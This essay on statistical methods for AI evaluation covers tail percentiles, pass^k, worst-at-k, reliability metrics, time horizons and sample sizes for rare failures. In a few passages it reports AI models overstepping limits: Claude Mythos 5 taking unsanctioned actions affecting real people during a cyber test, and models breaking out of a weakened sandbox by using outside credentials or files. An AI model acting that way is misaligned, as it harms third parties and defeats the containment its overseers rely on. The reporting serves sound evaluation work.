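Tail statistics can also make a problem look more serious without changing the conclusion. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 30 tasks covering truthfulness, safety and efficiency. It compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. On safety, the reasoning models were worse by 2.9 points on average. The gap was 2.1 points at the 50th percentile, 4.2 at the 25th, 7.0 at the 10th and 11.3 on the worst task. The reasoning models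 also did worse on truthfulness and efficiency by all of these measures, so the tail statistics did not change the main conclusion.

These percentiles rank tasks rather than prompts. There were only ten safety tasks, so the 10th percentile is close to the worst task's score. Each task's score is an average, so a few terrible answers in an otherwise good task would be hard to see in any of the figures.

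### What one worst prompt can show

The order changes more in *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), a small test of Saudi dialect. Native speakers wrote 31 prompts, many about idioms that mislead anyone who reads them literally. Graders awarded points for each element of a correct answer and deducted points for errors, so scores could be negative.

| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Worst prompt | Prompts below zero |
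| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 22.7 | −21.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6 | 61.5 | 33.7 | −44.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 16.6 | −6.2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 55.2 | 29.2 | −24.2 | 4 |

Kimi K3 has the highest mean, GPT-5.6 has the highest median, and Gemini 3.7 has the highest score on its worst prompt. If each prompt is weighted by the points available on it, GPT-5.6 also has a higher mean than Kimi K3, 54.3 to 52.9. The half-point gap between their unweighted means is far smaller than the standard errors, which are about four and six points.

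GPT-5.6's score of −44.8 shows that it can give a badly misleading answer to this kind of question, and the developer can study that answer and try to fix the cause. Kimi K3 scored 62 on the same prompt, so the question was answerable. The score doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 fails this way, because the researchers took one response per prompt and a second attempt might have gone much better. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.6's worst failures are twice as bad as Kimi K3's, because the size of a negative score depends on the penalties the experts chose.

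Averaging the three worst prompts, roughly the worst tenth, is a little safer than using only the single worst. GPT-5.6 scored about −45, −18 and −17 on these, averaging −27. Kimi K3 had only two negative scores, −21 and −6, so its average is at least −9. The single worst scores differ in the same direction, and GPT-5.6's larger standard deviation supports this result, but three prompts per model is still very little evidence. An operator worried about severe failures should write more prompts like these and run each one repeatedly before choosing between the two models.

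### Different wordings of one instruction

The wording of a request can also affect the quality of the results. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or group them. Users give these models a short instruction that describes the task. For each of 11 datasets, the researchers scored every model with each of about 40 plausible wordings of the instruction.

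The standard deviation across wordings was 2 to 6% of the mean score for a typical dataset, but 30 to 45% for some combinations of model and dataset. Most of the models' published scores were above the median across wordings, as one would expect if developers tend to report the instruction that worked best during development. Some were far below the median because the default instruction worked poorly for the model.

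The wording of the instruction was enough to change the ranking. One model rose from fifth to third when it got its best wording on each dataset and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it got its best wording and the others got their worst. A company could come close to that comparison by tuning the instruction for its own product and testing competitors carelessly, though nobody would run a public leaderboard that way.

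Which figure to report depends on who writes the instruction. If the operator fixes it, the relevant score is the one for that wording. Trying several wordings first is an easy way to improve that score, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found gains of up to ten percentage points. If users write their own instructions, the median over wordings describes a typical user and a low quantile describes an unlucky one. Both figures depend on the evaluator's wordings being similar to what users type.

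### When extreme values should count for less

Focusing on the tail can also make an evaluation worse. Developers usually monitor a language model's average loss during training. The loss on each token (a word or a piece of one) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one in a million, the loss is 13.8. A single one-in-a-million token therefore adds as much to the average as 20 tokens with a probability of 50%.

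In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model 120 invented facts and tested whether it could recall them when asked in new words. Between the 5th and 12th passes through the training data, the model's failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%, but its mean loss rose by 60%, which would normally suggest that it was getting much worse. Over all 12 passes, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate, compared with 0.27 for the mean.

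The median also matched output quality better than the mean did in a second experiment. The researchers trained small student models to imitate a larger set of predictions from a teacher model, and varied how many of the teacher's most likely next tokens each student learned from. The student trained on only the top five had the worst mean loss, 1.71, and the best median, 0.53. A language model that graded the students' stories gave it the highest score, 2.06 out of 5. The student trained on the teacher's full predictions had a mean loss of 1.49 but scored 1.92. These grades are low and close together, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

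In ordinary training runs, with models that differed only in size, learning rate and training time, the mean predicted the grades as well as the median did. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting a few percentiles alongside the mean and looking more closely when these give conflicting results. In the experiment with invented facts, the 95th percentile of loss also followed the failure rate fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, but the 99th percentile did not follow it at all.

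The median works here because loss is only a proxy for text quality, and a very high loss on one token in a story doesn't harm the reader. When the score measures harm directly, such as dollars lost or patients injured, the extreme values are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and a median would ignore them.

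## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time

An evaluator has to use a limited number of runs to estimate both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, and the runs are independent, then pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But an evaluator doesn't know p, only that the model succeeded c times in n runs. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. Suppose p is 50%, so that pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator makes two runs. A quarter of the time both succeed and the estimate is 100%. Half of the time one succeeds and the estimate is 25%. The rest of the time both fail and the estimate is 0%. The average estimate is 37.5%.

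Counting groups of runs removes this bias. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. C(c, k) of those groups contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, any group of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes, so the share of groups that contain only successes is also p^k on average.

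For example, suppose five of six runs succeed and k is 4. Five of the 15 possible groups of four runs leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. All 15 groups include at least one success, so pass@4 is 1.

| Successes in six runs | Mean score | pass@4 | pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
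| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These estimates are crude for a single prompt, but the errors cancel out over many prompts. Model A, which succeeds 90% of the time on every prompt, succeeds six times out of six on 53% of prompts, five times on 35% and four times on 10%. Weighting the pass^4 values in the table by these shares gives 0.9^4, or 65.6%.

Estimating pass^k requires at least k runs per prompt, and extra runs make the estimate more precise. On 100 prompts, the standard error of model A's pass^4 is about 4.8 percentage points with four runs per prompt and 3.8 with six.

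### Customer service agents and τ-bench

Programmers were the first to use pass@k, because automated tests can pick out the one working program among several attempts. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) argued that customer service needs a model to succeed on every attempt, and introduced pass^k to measure this.

Their benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records with software tools, and must follow a written company policy. A customer might want to return a water bottle and exchange a lamp. The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. A program checks that the database ends in that state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. When the task is repeated, the customer wants the same thing but may phrase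 it differently.

The best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been able to do some tasks almost every time.

More recent agents also solve some tasks only some of the time. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products, Kimi K3 had the highest mean score of 11 models, 73.8% over three runs per task. Its pass@3 was 87.6% and its pass^3 was 58.8%, so it solved about 59% of the tasks in all three runs, 29% in one or two, and 12% in none.

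A low pass^k can come from low ability or from inconsistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate the two by dividing pass^3 by the mean score. This ratio is the chance that two more runs on a task would succeed if the first one did. The ratio is 80% for Kimi K3's results on *E-Bench*.

### Worst-at-k for graded answers

Pass^k requires each answer to be marked pass or fail, but many answers are partly right. For these, an evaluator can report worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k runs. To estimate it, the evaluator can take every group of k runs, find the lowest score in each, and average those scores. Suppose six answers to one medical question score 40, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90, with a mean of 75. Of the 15 groups of four answers, ten include the 40, four have 70 as their lowest score, and one has 80. Worst-at-4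 is therefore (10 × 40 + 4 × 70 + 80) / 15, or about 51. If every score is 1 or 0, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k.

OpenAI used this measure in HealthBench, a 2025 test with 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test and wrote its grading criteria. The best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. A low score can mean anything from a missing detail to dangerous advice, so this gap doesn't show how many of the worst answers would have harmed a patient.

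*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) applied worst-at-k to six models, with 60 cases and ten answers per case. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k from 1 to 3, and about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10. MedGPT, a specialized medical model, lost about a third and scored highest throughout. Its developer, Medlinker, employs several of the study's researchers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence for MedGPT's lead.

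Worst-at-k never rises as k grows. With ten answers per case, worst-at-10 is the lowest of the ten scores, so one harsh grade from the judge can determine it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) used the same approach on 74 dental cases, but estimated the measure by drawing k of the ten scores at random. Averaging over every possible group of k scores, as in the example, avoids the noise that random draws add.

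### Sixteen successes in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's test with 544 easy prompts, measures consistency across similar prompts as well as repeated runs. Its prompts form 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues define a model's family pass^4 as the product of its pass^4 on the four prompts, which is the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, all succeed. If a model succeeds in all six runs on three of the prompts and in five of six on the fourth, its score for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

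The five models with the highest family pass^4 scored 96% to 98% on single runs but averaged 85.8% on families. The table shows five of the 18 models.

| Model | Mean score | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
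| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on families. The error bars are about three times as wide for families, but the gap is more than four times as large. Still, the stricter measure hardly changes the ranking. Sorting all 18 models by family pass^4 instead of mean score only swaps two pairs of neighbors and breaks one tie. The mean is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know which model is best.

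The researchers also report a "family reliability gap," which is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. Family pass@4 requires only one success in 16 runs on four different prompts, so a model can reach 100% while always failing three of the four prompts. The top models do score 100%, so the gap is mostly another way of reporting family pass^4.

More reasoning before answering often made the models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high effort. Almost all of the gain came from text-based math and algorithmic tasks, where the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision tasks, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

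Refusals also count as failures, which is reasonable for a test of harmless prompts because a refusal leaves the user without an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of its runs, but counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### What selecting difficult prompts does to the score

The test's prompts were chosen partly because models had failed them, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four runs. Each variant had to cause a failure in a similar check with seven models. The researchers then removed prompts that fewer than three of four people solved, along with families that had errors or ambiguities. Finally, they cut one variant, often the easiest, from each remaining family.

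Suppose troublesome prompts make up 5% of all easy requests, and a model fails 10% of its runs on them and never fails on the rest. It would score 90% on a test made up only of troublesome prompts, but it would fail only 0.5% of easy requests in everyday use. Nobody knows the real share of troublesome prompts, so no one can convert the exam's scores into a failure rate for ordinary requests.

The selection can also affect comparisons between companies. Of the seven models used to check variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company share weaknesses, the test may contain fewer of the prompts that OpenAI's models tend to fail. But 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target those models directly.

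People also make mistakes on these prompts. Four people attempted each original prompt once, without tools, and answered correctly 90.8% of the time on the prompts in the final test. All four were right on 86 of the 136 original prompts, or 63%, while Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on the same prompts was 95.6%. This comparison may matter to a company that replaces a team of people with a model, though four people answering once each is not the same as one person answering four times.

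### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study of 15 models, used many more measures. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
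| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks it gets right, and a score that combines both |
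| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety, where an average can hide rare catastrophes. The separate safety score can hide them too, because it is 1 minus the product of the chance of a breach and the average severity of a breach. An agent that does the most serious kind of harm on 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. The paper recommends treating any decline in safety as a hard limit on deployment.

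The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Many were also sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA.

Outcome consistency, one of the consistency metrics, scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time.

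Suppose an old agent always solves two of ten tasks and never solves the other eight. A new agent always solves five and solves the other five half the time. The mean score rises from 20% to 75%, and pass^5 rises from 20% to 52%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.5. The new agent is more reliable for most users, although someone who knows which tasks not to give the old agent might value its predictability.

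The same effect could help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, since a small model that fails many tasks every time would get a high consistency score. The study itself suggests this explanation for some models that were more consistent on harder tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, gives another explanation, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more.

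Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't account for the whole gap between accuracy and reliability. Part of the gap also arises because most models already handled tool failures and changed data formats well, which left those scores little room to rise. The results for individual metrics are more informative than the overall trend. For example, on GAIA the agents got no better at identifying their wrong answers, and some recent models got worse, which matters to anyone who planned to review only low-confidence answers.

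Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is reliable, but argue that current models are far from that, and that two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. The nearly unchanged ranking on *Humanity's First Exam* gives the objection some support, at least for choosing between models. But the ranking doesn't help an operator who needs to know whether the best available model is consistent enough.

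### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50% or 80%, require the reader to choose a level of reliability. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^b)

The number b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b), so an agent whose success falls slowly has a large gap between the two.

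The choice of success rate can change which agent looks better. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, at four hours and 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours and 30 minutes for a 50% success rate, and one hour and three minutes for 80%. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that long.

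When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure." Requiring a higher success rate helps up to a point, because the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which are more plentiful.

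METR's curve can't support calculations of horizons for 99% success. With the first estimates for Opus 4.6, the formula gives a horizon of about nine seconds. The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. The curve may therefore give the wrong success rates for short tasks, which determine a 99% horizon.

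The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any particular horizon.

### Choosing k

The value of k should match how many times someone will rely on the same prompt. For an agent that prepares the same report every working day, k = 5 gives the chance of a week without a failure. If each customer asks one question once, k should be 1, and pass^k is the mean score.

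Pass^k also assumes that the prompt stays the same. Model B, which either always succeeds or always fails on a given prompt, had a pass^4 of 90%, compared with 66% for model A. But if a user sends four different prompts chosen at random, each has a 90% chance of success with either model, so the chance that all four succeed is 66% for both, and B has no advantage. A test with families of similar prompts falls between these two cases, and suits a user who makes the same kind of request with different details each time.

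Evaluators can make the difference between two models look large or small by their choice of k, the number of attempts that must all succeed. Suppose one model succeeds 99% of the time on every prompt and another succeeds 98% of the time. Their scores differ by one point at k = 1. At k = 50 the scores are 61% and 36%, a gap of about 24 points, and at k = 500 both are below 1%. Evaluators should therefore choose k before they see the results, and report the mean score as well.

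Large values of k also require many runs, because six perfect runs are poor evidence that a model would succeed 100 times in a row. Model A gets six successes out of six on about half of its prompts, but its chance of 100 successes in a row is about one in 38,000.

### When retries and checks help

An occasional failure may not matter if someone notices it and can try again. A programmer whose coding assistant writes a broken function can run the tests, see them fail, and ask for another version. In that case, pass@k describes the programmer's experience better than pass^k.

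Extra attempts help some models more than others. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gets 68.7% of single runs right, and it answers 83.6% of prompts correctly at least once in four runs. For GPT-6.2 Astra, four attempts raise the figure only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because it fails the same prompts nearly every time. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on 1,064 questions about local cultures. Taking the best of up to 32 answers helped when a model had partial knowledge, but scores stayed low when it had little or none.

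Retrying also requires a way to detect the failure. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and the system retries once after a rejection. Model A, with its 90% success rate, then gives a correct answer 97.2% of the time. In 2.2% of cases, it gives a wrong answer that the checker misses. In the remaining 0.6%, the checker rejects both answers, so a person can take over.

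The same system can make things worse with model B. B always fails on a tenth of prompts, so a second attempt at one of these produces another wrong answer, which the checker may miss. With one attempt, 2% of B's answers are wrong and undetected. If the checker's mistakes are independent, this rises to 3.6% when the system allows two attempts and 8.9% when it allows ten. Retrying until an answer passes therefore turns most of B's detected failures into undetected ones.

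Running the model three times and taking the majority answer needs no checker, if software can compare the answers. This also raises A's success rate to 97.2%, but it triples the cost and leaves B's success rate unchanged.

Running a task again doesn't undo an action that has already taken effect. If an agent refunds the wrong order, a second run won't reverse that refund and might issue another. Yao and colleagues excluded one method that lets an agent reflect on a failure and try again, because a real customer service agent gets only one chance with each customer.

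If a product includes retries or checks, the evaluator can count the whole process as one run, from the user's request to the final answer or action. Pass^k then measures the consistency of what the user receives. The evaluator should record undetected errors separately from cases the system hands to a person, because an undetected error can be much more harmful than a handover, which takes some staff time.

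## How many tests a rare failure requires

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from the requests it will receive in use, and the agent never deletes a file it should have kept. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be about one in 23,000. The result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

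An upper confidence bound turns this into a single number. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, then all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 1,000 runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.299%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run. The probability that the rate is below 0.299% also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

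If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the approximation follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 1,000 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 0.3%. To show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean runs (29,956 by the exact formula).

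A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 580,000.

This tempts evaluators to try again after a failure. A system exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 passes a single test 5% of the time, but 23% of the time if the evaluator discards failed tests and allows five attempts. A developer who fixes the cause of the failure has a better reason to start over, but the new version needs its own 30,000 clean runs because the earlier runs tested a different system.

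### When some of the runs fail

The same reasoning works when the evaluator sees x failures. The upper bound is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

C(n, 0) (1 − p)^n + C(n, 1) p (1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n, x) p^x (1 − p)^(n−x) = 0.05

Statistical software solves this for p. The method is the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson method, after the statisticians who published it in 1934.

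| Failures observed | 95% upper bound after 1,000 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 0.77% | 77,500 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 169,600 |

Based on the last column, a test that allows some failures may be fairer than one that allows none. The evaluator can decide in advance to do about 170,000 runs and accept up to ten failures. A system whose failure rate is at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing, but one at half the limit passes about 77% of the time instead of 22%. This test requires almost six times as many runs as the one that allows no failures.

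To report a 95% interval instead of an upper bound, the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The observed rate is 21%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 10% to 36%.

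That is a wide interval, but nobody needs a narrower one to see a problem. Small tests are often good enough to show that a failure rate is too high. (The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the interval applies to that setup and not to ordinary use.)

### Why the usual error bars fail

The standard error formula for a mean, √(s(1 − s)/n), gives zero when every run succeeds. An evaluator who used it after 20 clean runs would report a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same defect, because every resample of 20 successes is also 20 successes.

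Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate by drawing 100 true rates at random and simulating 200 tests of each size for every rate. On 100-question tests, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

This small shortfall understates the problem for rare failures, because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and few of the simulated models failed rarely. If a model fails 1% of the time, 37% of 100-run tests will contain no failures. In those tests the usual interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so overall it can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

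Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for pass/fail data. They consider the exact method's intervals wider than necessary. Their advice is good for ordinary accuracy scores on small tests, but the exact method seems better for an upper bound on a rare failure. After n runs with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, while the exact bound is about 3/n. A system with a failure rate of 2.7/n would pass all n runs about 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

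### What the evaluator believed before the test

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates the evaluator considered plausible before testing, and updates it with the test results. The result is a probability, such as "there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.3%," which is what most readers think a confidence bound means.

The usual prior for pass/fail results is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After x failures in n runs, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + n − x. With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally plausible. After n clean runs, the 95% bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), almost identical to the bound without a prior.

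Other priors can give very different answers from the same 1,000 clean runs:

| Prior | 95% bound before the test | 95% bound after 1,000 clean runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rates equally plausible (a = b = 1) | 95% | 0.30% |
| More weight near 0% and 100% (a = b = 0.5) | 99.4% | 0.19% |
| Confident that failures are rare (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 0.030% | 0.027% |

The first two priors are both common defaults, yet the second gives a bound a third lower. With the third prior, the test barely changes the bound. An evaluator who reported only the final 0.027% would imply that 1,000 runs had established it, when nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

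A confident prior can be reasonable if it comes from evidence, such as 10,000 clean runs of the previous version, but evaluators then have to argue that the new version is similar enough for those runs to count. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the results determine the error bars, and they warn that subjective priors can introduce bias. For a safety decision, it is sensible to publish the bound before and after the test, as in the table, so that readers can see how much it depends on the prior.

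### Detecting, estimating and comparing

A test can be large enough to find a failure and still be far too small to measure how often it happens.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Failures this rare do occur in use. In its documentation of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of 1,000 typical requests would miss a behavior that rare more than nine times in ten.

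Estimating the rate takes many more runs. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is approximately one divided by the square root of the number of failures. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million runs if the failure rate is one in 10,000. Even then, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% above and below the estimate.

Comparing two models depends on the gap between them. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% statistical power, the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, the usual formula is:

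runs per model = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the power. An evaluator needs about 4,700 runs per model to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate.

| Goal | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See at least one failure, with 95% probability | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
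| Tell the rate from one half as large, with 80% power | 4,700 | 47,000 | 471,000 |
| Estimate the rate with a 10% relative standard error | 9,900 | 99,900 | 999,900 |

Every goal requires about ten times as many runs when the failure is ten times rarer. The first row also gives the number of runs without a failure needed to show that the rate is below the stated value, because the calculation is the same.

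The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of kinds of failure tested. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 kinds of failure in the same n runs and finds none. Each 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 64%. To hold that chance to 5%, the evaluator can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of error. This raises each bound from about 3/n to about 6/n, so covering 20 kinds of failure takes about twice as many runs as covering one to reach the same bound.

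### Telling 3.1% from 3.3%

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports the results for Anthropic's November release. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

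The formula gives about 120,000 independent runs per model to tell 3.1% from 3.3% with 80% power. With 1,700 runs per model, the 95% interval for the difference would extend from about 1.0 points in favor of Opus to 1.4 points in favor of Mythos. The power would be about 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. This gap is therefore not a reason to choose Mythos 5.2 over Opus 5.5. A few dozen runs per model would be enough to detect the much larger drop from 39%.

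Running both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of tests required if the models tend to fail together. If half of their failures fell on the same scenarios, the requirement would drop to about 63,000. If Opus 5.5 failed every scenario that Mythos 5.2 failed, it would drop to about 3,900, because only the extra failures of Opus would add noise.

Common outcomes are much easier to compare, as a capability result in the same article shows. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. That gap is about seven standard errors, even without pairing the results by vulnerability. About 280 vulnerabilities would have given 80% power to detect a gap that size.

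Paying for 120,000 runs may not be worthwhile, because a difference of 0.2 points doesn't matter if both rates are acceptable or both are unacceptable. An evaluator should choose the smallest difference that would affect the decision before calculating a sample size. For these two models, one or two points might be a sensible minimum, and telling 3% from 5% takes about 1,500 runs per model.

### Sample sizes for quantiles and tail averages

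Nearly the same calculation as for zero failures gives a confidence bound for a lower quantile. By definition, a randomly drawn prompt has a 95% chance of scoring above the 5th percentile, if there are no ties. The chance that all n prompts do so is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The lowest of 59 scores will therefore be at or below the true 5th percentile in at least 95% of repeated studies.

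If the lowest of 59 scores is 62, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of prompts would score 62 or more. This holds for any distribution of scores. Making the same claim about at least 99% of prompts requires 299 scores. The method goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks (1941), and nuclear engineers use it to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation.

With only 20 prompts, the lowest score would be a lower bound on the 5th percentile with 64% confidence, which is too low for a contract.

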